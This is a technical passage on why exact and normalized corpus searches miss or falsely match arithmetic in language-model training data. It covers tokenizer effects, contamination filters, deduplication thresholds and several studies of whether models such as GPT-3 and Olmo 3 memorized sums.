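A multiplication table shows that 7 times 5 is 35, but no string in it states this. The 7 is at the start of a row, the 5 is at the top of a column, and the 35 is where they meet. In plain text, the 5 may be dozens of tokens away from the other two. A spreadsheet saved as text might have the line "7,5,35", which leaves out the operation. Unless the column headings are nearby, a reader can't tell whether the line records a product or three unrelated measurements.

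People often write addition with the numbers stacked in a column, with a line break after each and a row of hyphens above the answer. An exact-match query for such a sum would have to reproduce the line breaks and the spaces that align the digits.

An AND search for the three numbers near each other can find such cases, but it doesn't work well for short numbers because they are too common. Any table of small numbers is likely to contain a 7, a 5 and a 35 within 100 tokens. Each also has far more than 50,000 matches in a large corpus, so infini-gram would estimate the count from a sample. The method is more practical for longer numbers, such as 8302080, 3529456 and their sum 11831536, provided the query also covers the versions with commas.

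### Decimals in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace allows a period token only at the end of a matching span. Llama-2's tokenizer uses the same token for a decimal point and a full stop. The published rules therefore imply that OLMoTrace can never highlight a whole decimal number as one match, but this inference was not tested on the running software.

Suppose a model writes "It is about 3.14 in all", and the training data contain exactly that sentence. The tokens are:

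▁It ▁is ▁about ▁ 3 . 1 4 ▁in ▁all

1. The longest match from "It" is the whole sentence.
2. The sentence has a period in the middle, so the engine removes tokens from the end until the period comes last. This leaves "It is about 3."
3. The next token in the response is "1", which has no "▁" and so doesn't begin a word. The engine removes more tokens until the span ends at a word boundary, which leaves "It is about".
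4. After the number, a new span can start at "in", which gives "in all".

The tool would find two short spans with a gap where the number was, even though the full sentence is in the training data. The third step assumes that the software doesn't count a bare digit as the beginning of a word. If it does, the spans are "It is about 3." and "14 in all". They touch but don't overlap, so the tool still doesn't merge them.

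That second possibility can produce a false match. If a response contains "7.7+5=12.7", the piece that follows the first decimal point and ends with the second would be "7+5=12.", which also occurs wherever someone ends a sentence with that sum. The tool could then present a document about 7 + 5 as a match for part of 7.7 + 5.

The rule also affects prices, version numbers and dates written with points. It doesn't affect "3,14", which has a decimal comma, or "1,234", which has an English thousands separator. The calculation that ends in 210 contains only whole numbers, so the rule left it intact. Someone using OLMoTrace to trace a model's figures can therefore find matches for whole numbers but not for numbers with a decimal point, even when the training data contain both.

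The rules also imply a different weakness for whole numbers, which can match the beginning of a longer number in a training document. OLMoTrace checks for complete words in the model's response, not in the document. Suppose the response is "It costs 12 dollars", and the closest training text is "It costs 125 pesos". Both begin with the tokens ▁It ▁costs ▁ 1 2. The next token in the response is "▁dollars", which begins a word, so "It costs 12" passes as a complete span although the number in the document is 125. OLMoTrace's later filter would probably drop a span this short and ordinary, but a longer one with rarer words could remain, and the reader would have to open the document to notice the different number.

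## Loosening the match: normalization, overlap thresholds and what exact search misses

An exact search misses a copy that has one comma out of place. Developers who need to find such copies, usually to keep test questions out of the training data, compare texts more loosely. They normalize both texts, for example by lowercasing them, and accept a partial overlap as a match. This finds more copies, but it also treats some different texts as the same, which happens easily with arithmetic problems.

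### Completions that survive an exact filter

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who found that a retrained model could still complete many sequences after the team had deleted every exact copy, also tried stricter filters. These deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run with one of the sequences. The corpus had 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, and these are the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

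| Shared run that led to deletion | Training data kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

With the exact filter, the share was about 40% for three of the four model sizes and 48% for the smallest. The five-token filter worked best, but it deleted almost a third of the training data. Most of that text probably shared only an ordinary phrase with the sequences.

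For each of six surviving sequences, the team found close variants, meaning passages that differed by fewer than 20 token edits. One sequence quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. One of its variants lacks the comma after "prosecutions" and has "state" where the deleted sequence has "State". Another replaces "speedy and public" with three dots and splits "wherein" into "where in".

The first copy still shares 19 consecutive words and commas with the deleted sequence, between the missing comma and the changed capital. If each word and comma is one token, a 20-token filter keeps the copy but a 10-token filter deletes it. Lowercasing both texts and removing the punctuation would extend the shared run to 32 words.

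Normalization would not have made some of the other neighbours match. A site that sells essays used the same sentences on many pages and changed only the essay's title. A numbered list of "Problems" had a neighbour that listed "Articles" in the same layout.

Even after the five-token filter, the new model, given the first lines of a ten times table, continued it correctly from "10 x 3 =" to "10 x 7 = 70". If each number and sign is one token, "10 x 4 = 40" is a run of five, so the filter deleted every passage that contained it in that form. It did not delete "10×4=40", "10 * 4 = 40" or "ten fours are forty". The model may have learned the table from such copies or continued the pattern, and we can't tell which, even with this strict filter.

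### What current filters compare

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. *Contamination* means that some of its questions are in the training data, where a model could learn the answers. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a machine-translated training corpus, checking for contamination with n-grams became standard practice with the GPT-3 models. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4's developers looked for shared substrings of 50 characters, while Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

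*MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, uses 13-word runs, a size it traces to GPT-3 and the Pile. Before forming the runs, its program applies NFKC, converts the text to lower case and removes *stop words* (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so a run may cover 20 or more words of the original sentence. The program also ignores runs that occur in a benchmark's practice questions.

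Other recent filters match text differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, introduced a program called decon that scores partial matches. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, reused it. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compare runs of words. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) and *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describe models that write proofs for Lean, a proof-checking program, and both compare whole problem statements.

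| Filter | Unit | Erased or merged first | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | runs of tokens | no rule given for case or punctuation | weighted score above a threshold |
| *Jais 3* | runs of 8 tokens | Arabic spelling variants | weighted score of 0.8 |
| *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* | runs of 8 words | case, punctuation, extra spaces | similarity of 0.8 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | runs of 8 and 13 words | repeated boilerplate | half of the question's runs, then a model's judgment |
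| *Pythagoras-Prover* | whole statement | case, punctuation, extra spaces, number formats | identical after these changes |
| *daVinci-Prover* | whole statement | Unicode and mathematical variants | identical, with at least 12 content tokens |

In addition to the filtering shown in the table for proof-writing models, *Pythagoras-Prover* discards any training example that shares a run of ten units with a test problem, or a run of five in Lean code, whose vocabulary is less varied. *daVinci-Prover* sets its minimum length because short, generic statements would cause false matches, and it leaves approximate matches for people to review.

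Nearly all of these rules can't match a short sum. "7+5=12" has only five or six tokens, too few for a rule that requires eight in a row to match. This may be acceptable to a developer, since few test questions are so short. But if such a filter finds no match, a researcher can't treat that as evidence that the sum is absent from the training data.

The amount of text in a matching run of tokens also depends on the tokenizer. According to *Jais 3*, the cl100k tokenizer uses an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, while the model's own tokenizer uses 1.86. A run of eight tokens therefore covers about two Arabic words with cl100k and more than four with the model's tokenizer. The developers used their own tokenizer because two-word runs would often match by chance.

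Even a long overlap doesn't always mean that a test question leaked. The Jais team found Quranic verses and stock instructions both in the benchmarks and in thousands of training documents, and one item matched 11,485 documents. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* describes a data-cleaning tool that leaves a matching phrase in the corpus if it occurs more often than a limit the user sets. That makes sense for boilerplate, but the tool would also leave in an arithmetic problem that appears often.

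### How Olmo 3's filter scores a partial match

The decon program works roughly like this:

1. It divides each test item into a question, an answer and, for reading tests, a passage. It then records which items contain each run of tokens.
2. It samples runs from a training document at regular intervals. When it finds one that also occurs in a test item, it moves outward in both directions and collects further shared runs.
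3. It gives up on a test item after 11 runs that don't match. With runs of five tokens, one changed token breaks five runs, so the search can continue past at least two such changes.
4. It scores the overlap between the document and the question, giving rare runs more weight.
5. It combines this score with the scores for the answer and the passage.

If *w*(*x*) is the weight of a run *x*, the question's score is

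overlap = Σ *w*(*x*) over the question's runs found in the document / Σ *w*(*x*) over all the question's runs.

For an item with a question and an answer, the question normally counts for 75% of the final score and the answer for 25%. The question counts for less if it has fewer than 20 distinct runs. Short items need a closer match than long ones.

An overlap threshold that tolerates small edits can match two arithmetic word problems with different answers. Suppose two such problems are each 60 tokens long and differ only in one number, a single token near the middle. Each has 56 runs of five tokens, and they share 51 of them. With equal weights, the overlap is 91%, well above a threshold of 0.8. With runs of eight tokens, they share 45 out of 53, or about 85%, which still passes the threshold of 0.8 that the Jais team used with runs of that length.

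Olmo 3's filter reduces this risk by also looking for the test item's answer near the matching question. A developer loses little by deleting a few extra word problems, but each one is a false match for someone checking whether the training data contained a particular calculation.

The filter found a lot of real contamination in the data for Olmo 3's *midtraining*, a later stage of training on selected text. Some sources contained complete test sets, often with their questions and answers inserted into a template. For DROP, a reading test, the team removed more than 60,000 practice examples.

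They then trained one model on the cleaned data and one on the original data. As expected, scores on DROP were lower without the contaminated text. But GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had leaked completely into the original data, and the model trained on the cleaned data still did better on it. The developers of another model, Marin, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being in a different format from the test, an explanation the report repeats. If that is right, a loose search can find copies that did little to help the model on the test.

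### One changed word and an 80% threshold

Many programs measure similarity with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of distinct runs two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Suppose a text has *N* runs of *n* words, all different, and a copy has one changed word near the middle. The change breaks *n* runs in the original and creates *n* new ones in the copy, so

*J* = (*N* − *n*) / (*N* + *n*).

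This reaches 0.8 only if *N* is at least 9*n*, so the text must have at least 10*n* − 1 words. A single changed word therefore takes any text shorter than 49 words below the threshold with five-word runs, and any text shorter than 129 words with 13-word runs. Most arithmetic exercises are shorter than 49 words.

*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, got different results from strict and loose overlap settings. It checked whether 2.15 million training examples for an Olmo 3 model overlapped with the paper's own documents and test questions. With 13-word runs and a threshold of 0.8, it found no matches. With five-word runs and a looser threshold, it found two passages from a chemistry textbook that shared about 20–30% of their runs with exercise prompts. The paper notes that the stricter check can't detect paraphrases.

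They also measured *containment*, the share of the shorter text's runs that occur in the longer one. A short exercise copied into a long textbook chapter has a containment of 100% but a Jaccard index close to zero, because the chapter has many other runs. Containment is therefore more useful for finding a sum or a test question inside a web page.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents before training, also uses the Jaccard index. *Olmo 3* describes three stages. The first removes identical documents by comparing a short code computed from each text, leaving 12.7 billion documents. Changing a single character changes the code, so the second stage looks for pairs of documents with a Jaccard index of about 0.8, based on runs of five tokens. The third looks for repeated stretches of at least 500 bytes.

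Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the second stage uses *MinHash*, which summarizes each document in a short list of numbers. The developers divide the list into 26 groups of 11 and compare two documents only if at least one group is identical. For a pair with Jaccard index *J*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *J*<sup>11</sup>)<sup>26</sup>.

The chance that a pair is flagged as a candidate match is about 9% for an index of 0.6, 40% for 0.7, 90% for 0.8 and almost 100% for 0.9. The threshold is gradual, so roughly one pair in ten at 0.8 is missed. A second check then calculates the index directly for most of the candidates to remove false matches. None of the three stages removes a repeated sum from two otherwise different pages, so common sums keep many of their copies.

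### What normalization does to sums

Rules designed for sentences can erase the part of a calculation that matters. This table shows three of them:

| Text | Symbols deleted | Symbols replaced by spaces | Each digit replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7+5 | 75 | 7 5 | 0+0 |
| 7-5 | 75 | 7 5 | 0-0 |
| 9+4 | 94 | 9 4 | 0+0 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 00 |
| 12.5 | 125 | 12 5 | 00.0 |
| 1,234 | 1234 | 1 234 | 0,000 |
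| 1234 | 1234 | 1234 | 0000 |

Deleting symbols lets "1,234" match "1234", which is usually what a researcher wants. But it also turns both "7+5" and "7-5" into "75", "12.5" into "125", and the equation "7+5=12" into "7512". Replacing symbols with spaces distinguishes "7+5" from "75" but not from "7-5", and "1,234" no longer matches "1234".

This does little harm in a long word problem, because phrases such as "how many are left" usually make the operation clear and a filter compares many words at once. It does the most harm in bare equations.

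Programs also differ in what they count as punctuation, so two filters that both "strip punctuation" can treat the same equation differently. Unicode classes "+" and "=" as symbols, but the hyphen, asterisk and slash as punctuation. A program that deletes only Unicode punctuation would leave "7+5" unchanged but turn "7-5", "7\*5" and "7/5" into "75". Python's standard punctuation list includes all five characters, so a program that deletes everything on it would turn "7+5" into "75" as well.

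A search engine can make such changes before a researcher types a query. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) analysed several large text collections. According to Xu and colleagues, they indexed 35 terabytes of text with Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine. Elasticsearch passes text through an *analyzer*, a configurable set of rules that splits it into terms and can normalize them.

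If the analyzer keeps only words and numbers, the index contains no "+" or "=". A phrase search for "7+5=12" then looks for 7, 5 and 12 in a row and also matches "7-5=12" and the date "7/5/12". The analyzer's rules also determine whether "1,234" is one term or two. A query can't restore a sign missing from the index, so anyone who uses such an index for arithmetic should first check which terms the analyzer produces from a test equation.

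Replacing digits with a placeholder is more drastic. It can make sense in deduplication, where two copies of a web page may differ only in a date or a visitor count. But it would turn all 45 correct sums of two one-digit numbers with a two-digit answer (counting 7+5 and 5+7 separately) into "0+0=00", along with every wrong sum of the same form. If the placeholder stood for a whole number instead of a digit, all additions of two numbers would become identical.

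Ignoring digits could change the training data as well as the count of matches. Suppose a website has a thousand worksheets with the same layout and different sums. A deduplication program that ignored digits would treat them as copies and keep one. Most of the sums would then be missing from the training data, even though a search of the original web pages would find them.

*Pythagoras-Prover* handles numbers more safely by converting numerals to a standard form before comparing problem statements. If the conversion merges only different ways of writing the same number, 1,234 matches 1234 but 7+5 stays different from 9+4. However, the filter also removes punctuation, which may delete the operators in a bare equation.

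A later stage of the same filter strips variable names and constants from proofs, then looks for training proofs with nearly the same structure as a test proof. This finds proofs that someone has copied and relabelled. A similar search could show whether the training data included a *method* of addition, but not whether it included the answer to a particular sum.

Arabic has a comparable problem. The Jais team removed the optional marks that show short vowels because writers use them inconsistently, but some benchmarks test whether a model can add these marks. Normalization makes the question and answer in such a test identical, so a search can find the sentence but can't show whether the training data contained the marked form.

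### The infini-gram mini contamination study

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to look for 24 benchmarks in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and recent web crawls. They did not normalize the text and relied on partial overlap alone. They searched for every 50-character substring that begins at a new word in each test question, or in the passage for a reading test. They called a question "clean" if less than 20% of the substrings occurred anywhere in the corpus, "suspicious" if at least 20% but less than 80% did, and "dirty" if 80% or more did.

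These are the percentages of dirty questions for six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
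| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The paper is inconsistent about GSM8K. Its appendix lists 4 of 1,000 questions as dirty in DCLM-baseline (0.4%) and 76 of 1,000 in the January crawl. This inconsistency doesn't affect the comparison with MMLU in DCLM-baseline. The AIME figures are based on only 30 questions, so 10% is three questions.

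To check the matches, the team gave GPT-4o-mini each dirty question with the text around its rarest matching substring. The model classified 1% of the matches in DCLM-baseline as false, and about 3% in the Pile and the January crawl. These were mostly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appears in a page of unrelated example sentences. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own form.

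The low error rate applies only to the questions that the search found. It doesn't measure how many copies the case-sensitive search missed.

By a rough calculation, a 200-character question has 26 substrings, assuming six characters per word including the space. One curly apostrophe near the middle breaks eight or nine of them, which leaves about two-thirds matching and moves the question from dirty to suspicious. Three differences about 50 characters apart can leave only one match, and the question then counts as clean even though a person would call the two texts identical. Line breaks every 70 characters in a text file could have nearly the same effect.

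### Could markup explain the low rates in mathematics?

Mathematical text has more variants than ordinary prose, so the true rates for mathematics benchmarks might be much higher than those in the table. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a partial answer.

For GSM8K, timing is a more likely explanation than markup. Its questions are short stories in plain English with a few numbers, so they have little markup to vary. The benchmark came out in 2021, after the Pile and only about a year before the end of DCLM-baseline's data. By January 2025, the rate had risen to 5.5%, mainly because one dataset on the website Hugging Face reuses the questions.

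MATH-500 is a harder case because its problems are full of LaTeX formulas. A copy with different markup would probably match in the sentences between the formulas but not in the formulas, so it would be labeled suspicious instead of dirty. In DCLM-baseline, 48 of the 500 problems are suspicious and 16 are dirty. ARC-Challenge, which has little mathematical notation, has 4 suspicious questions and more than 300 dirty ones. This difference is consistent with markup hiding some copies of MATH-500, but competition problems also share stock phrases, which could produce partial matches without copying.

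Markup probably isn't the main cause of the low rate for MATH-500 in the January crawl. The rate was 0.6% in that crawl and 7.8% in the next, even though the team extracted the text of both with the same program and mathematical notation did not change between them. The low January figure therefore mostly reflects which pages the crawler visited. Both figures may still leave out some copies.

A direct test would search the web pages for MATH-500 questions with and without normalized formulas, to show how many copies the search misses because their markup differs. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of contamination filters, uses a matching program that first standardizes spaces, case and LaTeX macros (the commands that produce mathematical symbols). The test could apply all of these rules, then repeat the search without the LaTeX rule. The program has to normalize the corpus as well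 as the questions, so a byte index of the original pages isn't enough.

### Paraphrases, translations and changed numbers

Character normalization cannot match "seven plus five is twelve" with its French translation. *MultiSynt/MT* warns that translated test questions can escape simple checks for overlapping text. For a training experiment, the paper therefore removes the matches from the English documents before translating them. It also compares the resulting model with one trained on the unfiltered data, and neither has a consistent advantage.

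To find paraphrases, some developers use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a filter that combines embeddings with word matching. It compares the training prompt and the test question in overlapping windows of 512 bytes. If the closest pair of windows has a similarity of at least 0.75, or at least half of the question's word runs occur in the prompt, another model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both texts. The filter removes the prompt only if that model labels it as contamination and rates it serious enough.

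Embedding a whole training corpus takes a lot of compute. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers embedded all of the data used to turn Olmo 3 into an assistant, but only 1% of its main training data. A sample this size can be used to estimate how common paraphrases are, but not to reliably check whether a particular question has one, because a paraphrase that occurs once in the full data has only about a 1% chance of being in the sample.

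Matching is also difficult when a problem's numbers have been changed. The program in *What Should We Remove?* uses a language model to sort some of the possible matches into four groups ("same", "subsumes", "variant" and "different") and flags only the first two. A copy of a problem with new numbers would probably count as a variant and stay in the training data. "What is 324 times 87332?" and "What is 324 times 87342?" may have nearly identical embeddings, but a model that had stored the answer to one would still have to work out the other.

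## Searches for arithmetic problems in training data

Researchers have looked for arithmetic in training data by searching for exact strings, by counting numbers that occur near each other, and by reading documents for an answer, however it is worded. Each method finds some calculations that the others miss, so the results are hard to compare without knowing what each search counted as a match.

### Two patterns for three-digit problems

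*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model on 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic. With a few solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions. The developers then searched the training data to check whether the model had memorized these problems.

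For the sum of 123 and 456, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" would have searched the training data for "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". The paper gives only the addition patterns, so the subtraction search presumably used a minus sign and the word "minus". The searches found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The paper concluded that the model could have memorized only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. It also reported that the model often failed to carry a 1 in its wrong answers, which suggests that it was calculating.

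Neither pattern includes the answer, so a match doesn't show that the corpus contained an answer, correct or not. Some of the 17 matches may also be spurious. If the search compared characters without checking what followed the match, "123 plus 45" would match inside "123 plus 456". The developers drew the numbers from 0 to 999, so about one problem in five had at least one number below 100.

Hidden matches are probably the bigger problem. Both patterns miss all of these:

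| Text in the corpus | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|
| 123+456=579 | no spaces |
| 456 + 123 = 579 | numbers in the other order |
| 123 + 456 is 579 | no equals sign |
| £123 + £456 = £579 | currency signs |
| The sum of 123 and 456 is 579 | different wording |
| 579 - 456 = 123 | same fact, written as a subtraction |
| 123 above 456 in a column | line break between the numbers |

Thousands separators, at least, don't matter here, because none of the numbers being added reaches 1,000.

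GPT-3 got about 1,604 of the 2,000 additions right. If it had recalled all of those answers from the corpus, the search must have missed all but about one in 94 of the sums that were there. That seems unlikely, because a sum with many copies counts as found if just one copy fits either pattern. But the search can't rule out that GPT-3 recalled a substantial minority of the answers.

The model's performance on subtractions is also hard to explain by recall, since it did better on them even though the search found far fewer. The search method may account for some of the difference in matches. If it used a hyphen, for example, it missed every subtraction typeset with a true minus sign.

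### Counting numbers instead of whole sums

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) objected in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that a low count of exact phrases doesn't show that a model's arithmetic is independent of its training data. They found that accuracy depends on how often the individual numbers appear in that data.

Researchers studied GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile. Their program split the Pile's text at white space and counted every integer with fewer than seven digits. It also counted how often two numbers occurred within five words of each other. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", in which the first number had at most two digits and the second was from 1 to 50.

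For each way of counting, they sorted the problems by frequency and calculated a *performance gap*:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

These are GPT-J-6B's results with two solved examples in the prompt. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
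| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The model's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference. Small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are both common and easy to multiply, which could produce part of the gap, though this doesn't explain the results for 23 and 24 well. When the prompt had eight examples, the gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years. The model got 99.6% right, probably because it only had to add a zero.

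The counting method can also miss arithmetic problems and count unrelated numbers. If the program split text only at white space, it treated "23×18=414" as a single word that isn't an integer, and counted none of the three numbers. It would have counted all three in "23 × 18 = 414", where spaces separate them. It would also have counted 23 and 414 as a pair in a list of page numbers.

Errors that affect all numbers equally would hardly change the gap, but some errors probably affect certain numbers more than others. For example, 24 often occurs in "24-hour" and "24/7", which such a program would skip. The count is best understood as a measure of how familiar a number is. It doesn't show whether the corpus contained a particular product.

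### Searching for an answer in any form

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which training documents had affected a model's answer, then checked whether those documents contained the answer. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million 512-token passages from the models' pretraining data.

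A passage's *influence* on an answer is roughly how much the answer's probability would change if the model were trained without that passage. Retraining a model for every passage is impractical, so the team approximated influence mathematically. They tested the method by fine-tuning a model on 8,000 examples from DROP, the reading test. The model's accuracy was 57% when they removed 2,000 random examples from the fine-tuning data, but 38% when they removed the 2,000 that the method ranked most influential.

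Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model's mathematical questions included two-step calculations such as `(7 - 4) * 7`. For each question, the team ranked all 5 million passages by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

Their search covered far more formats than the one for GPT-3. For the equation 5x + 21 = 91, a program generated dozens of search strings, including "70/5", "70 / 5", "70 divided by 5 is 14" and "91 minus 21", as well as the bare numbers. People then read the matches.

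A larger model, Command R+, also searched the top 500 passages for each question. It was instructed to accept a calculation written in words, told as a story, with the numbers in another order, or inside a longer calculation, but not a sum rearranged as a subtraction, such as "6 − 2 = 4" for "4 + 2 = 6". Command R+ found every answer that people had found with the search strings and some that they had missed, so even a long list of spellings didn't catch every match.

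| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 2 questions |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | none |

The paper gives the two questions as 7.4% of the total, which fits a total of 27 questions better than 40. For both questions, the two steps of the calculation were in separate passages, and the team counted this as an answer.

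The answers might have been missing from the sample, so the team also searched a random part of it. They found at least one step outside the top 500 passages for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For one question they found both steps, in passages ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

An ordinary corpus search would have found these passages, although they seem to have contributed little to the model's answer. Across all the mathematical questions given to the smaller model, the team found 43 passages that stated a step, and only 9 of them were in the top 0.02% by influence. For the factual questions, 35 of the 73 passages that contained the answer were in the top 0.02%.

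The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed similar calculations with other numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, many gave the formula for the slope or a computer program that calculates it. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and weren't retrieving the answers.

Two passages show how hard it is to find the steps by searching for exact strings. One question needed 5 + 4 = 9, and a passage with a list of puzzle solutions contained "4+5=9". GPT-3's search patterns would have missed it because the numbers are in a different order and the spaces are missing. Another question needed 5 − 3 = 2. A worksheet on the order of operations has "2(5-3)" on one side of an equals sign and "2(2)" on the other, so it shows the result without containing "5-3=2". This worksheet was among the ten most influential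 passages for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most likely because it demonstrates the method.

The sample is only a small part of the pretraining data, so more influential passages that state the answers may exist outside it. The team thinks this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the passages they found were so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which is a more serious gap if those data contain many short exercises with answers.

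### Additions in Olmo 3's post-training data

Dalton searched the post-training data for another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its post-training has three stages: imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning), learning from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization), and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The public data for these stages contain 2,581,998 records.

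The test set had 128 additions at each of three lengths. After removing duplicates, 98 different equations remained at each length:

| Digits | Equations found | Final model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 of 98 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 of 98 | 82% |
| 6 | 0 of 98 | 70% |

(The accuracies are averages over groups of problems with different lengths of carry chain, the number of neighbouring columns through which a carry passes.)

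An equation counted as found if its "exact symbolic addition relation" appeared in a model's input or together with the expected answer. Dalton doesn't explain how the program recognized such a relation. It may have ignored spaces or required a fixed format. A sum written as a word problem probably didn't count. A sum with the numbers swapped probably didn't either, since the paper describes the equations as "ordered". The four- and six-digit searches could also have missed numbers written with commas. The study's code is public, so anyone reusing the result can check the rule there.

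The 22 missing two-digit sums are probably in the pretraining data, which Dalton didn't search. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large corpus is likely to contain nearly all of their sums. At each of the three stages, the model got no more than six of its 256 two-digit answers wrong, so it must have solved most of the missing sums too.

The only four-digit match is 9999+1=10000, a natural example for teaching how to carry, and its second number has only one digit. It may also have appeared in the test set many times. Removing duplicates eliminated exactly 30 equations at every length, which could hardly happen by chance with random six-digit numbers, so some groups of test problems probably repeat a fixed equation. 9999+1 belongs to the group in which a carry passes through every digit, and that group had the highest accuracy at all three stages (96.8% to 100%).

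For longer sums, the number of possible equations matters more than the format. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and 810 billion of six-digit numbers. If every record contained one random addition of the right length, a particular four-digit sum would have about a 3% chance of being in the data, and a particular six-digit sum about 3 chances in a million. Even a search that recognized every format would have found almost none of the random six-digit sums.

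Searching the pretraining data would make little difference, because a corpus would need 8.1 billion different six-digit additions to contain just 1% of them. For most of the random six-digit equations it solved, the model can't have memorized the whole equation. It must have combined smaller pieces, perhaps digit by digit, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found in OLMo 2 and other models. This is consistent with Dalton's caution about learned arithmetic patterns.

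Formats that a search misses matter most for sums of intermediate length, such as the three-digit problems used to test GPT-3. Only a million such problems exist, so a large corpus could contain many of them in some form.

Dalton describes a second memorization test that doesn't depend on a search. It compares each equation with others that have the same result and the same carries. For example, 47+38 and 56+29 both equal 85 and both carry a 1 from the units column. A model that had memorized only the first should do worse on the second. Dalton prepared 1,084 such variants, but the paper's appendix on memorization reports only the search.

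### Sums with separated or reversed digits

Dalton also changed the format of the problems. In one test, a vertical bar separated the digits of each number, so that 123 became "1|2|3". In another, the model had to write its answer backwards, with 6912 as 2196. The prompts explained both formats. Accuracy fell after every stage of post-training:

| After which stage | Standard format | Bars between digits | Reversed answer |
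|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.6% | 62.5% | 22.7% |
| Preference optimization | 78.7% | 67.5% | 43.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | 85.9% | 56.3% | 56.9% |

Dalton warns that the three formats used different equations, so the differences partly reflect the choice of problems. Half of the 384 problems in the standard set had specially constructed carry patterns, while the other two sets each had 192 random problems. The results also leave out responses cut off by the length limit, which may have happened more often in one format than in another.

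These differences seem too small to explain a fall from 81.6% to 22.7%. The easiest group, with the longest carry chains, made up an eighth of the standard set, and removing it would lower the average by only about two points.

We would expect accuracy to fall if the model looks up familiar strings, because "1|2|3" is unfamiliar. But accuracy could also fall if the model calculates. Olmo 3's tokenizer puts up to three digits in one token, and the bars force each digit into its own token, so a procedure the model learned for "123" may not work as well on separate digits.

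Reversing the answer leaves the problem unchanged but adds a final step, so the model could get the correct sum and still make a mistake when reversing it. Accuracy on reversed answers rose with each stage of post-training, which could mean the model got better at following the unusual instruction. A fairer comparison would use the same equations in all three formats and also ask the model to reverse numbers without doing any addition.

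### A formula that matched in LaTeX

The step from a competition problem that OLMoTrace traced to the post-training data, choosing four things from ten, is a much longer string than a simple sum:

`\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!(10-4)!} = 210`

This string has 43 characters, and only the last three are the result. The rest is the standard definition of a binomial coefficient with 10 and 4 filled in, and anyone who writes it out in LaTeX is likely to produce nearly the same characters. In a novel, a match this long would be strong evidence of copying, but here most of it shows only that the model and the training document follow the same mathematical conventions. The model may well have learned those conventions from its post-training data without learning this result there.

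LaTeX also makes OLMoTrace more likely to display the match, because commands such as `\binom` and `\frac` help a formula pass the tool's filter, which keeps long spans with uncommon tokens. "Ten choose four is 210" states the same fact in a few ordinary words, so the filter might have dropped it even if the training data contained it.

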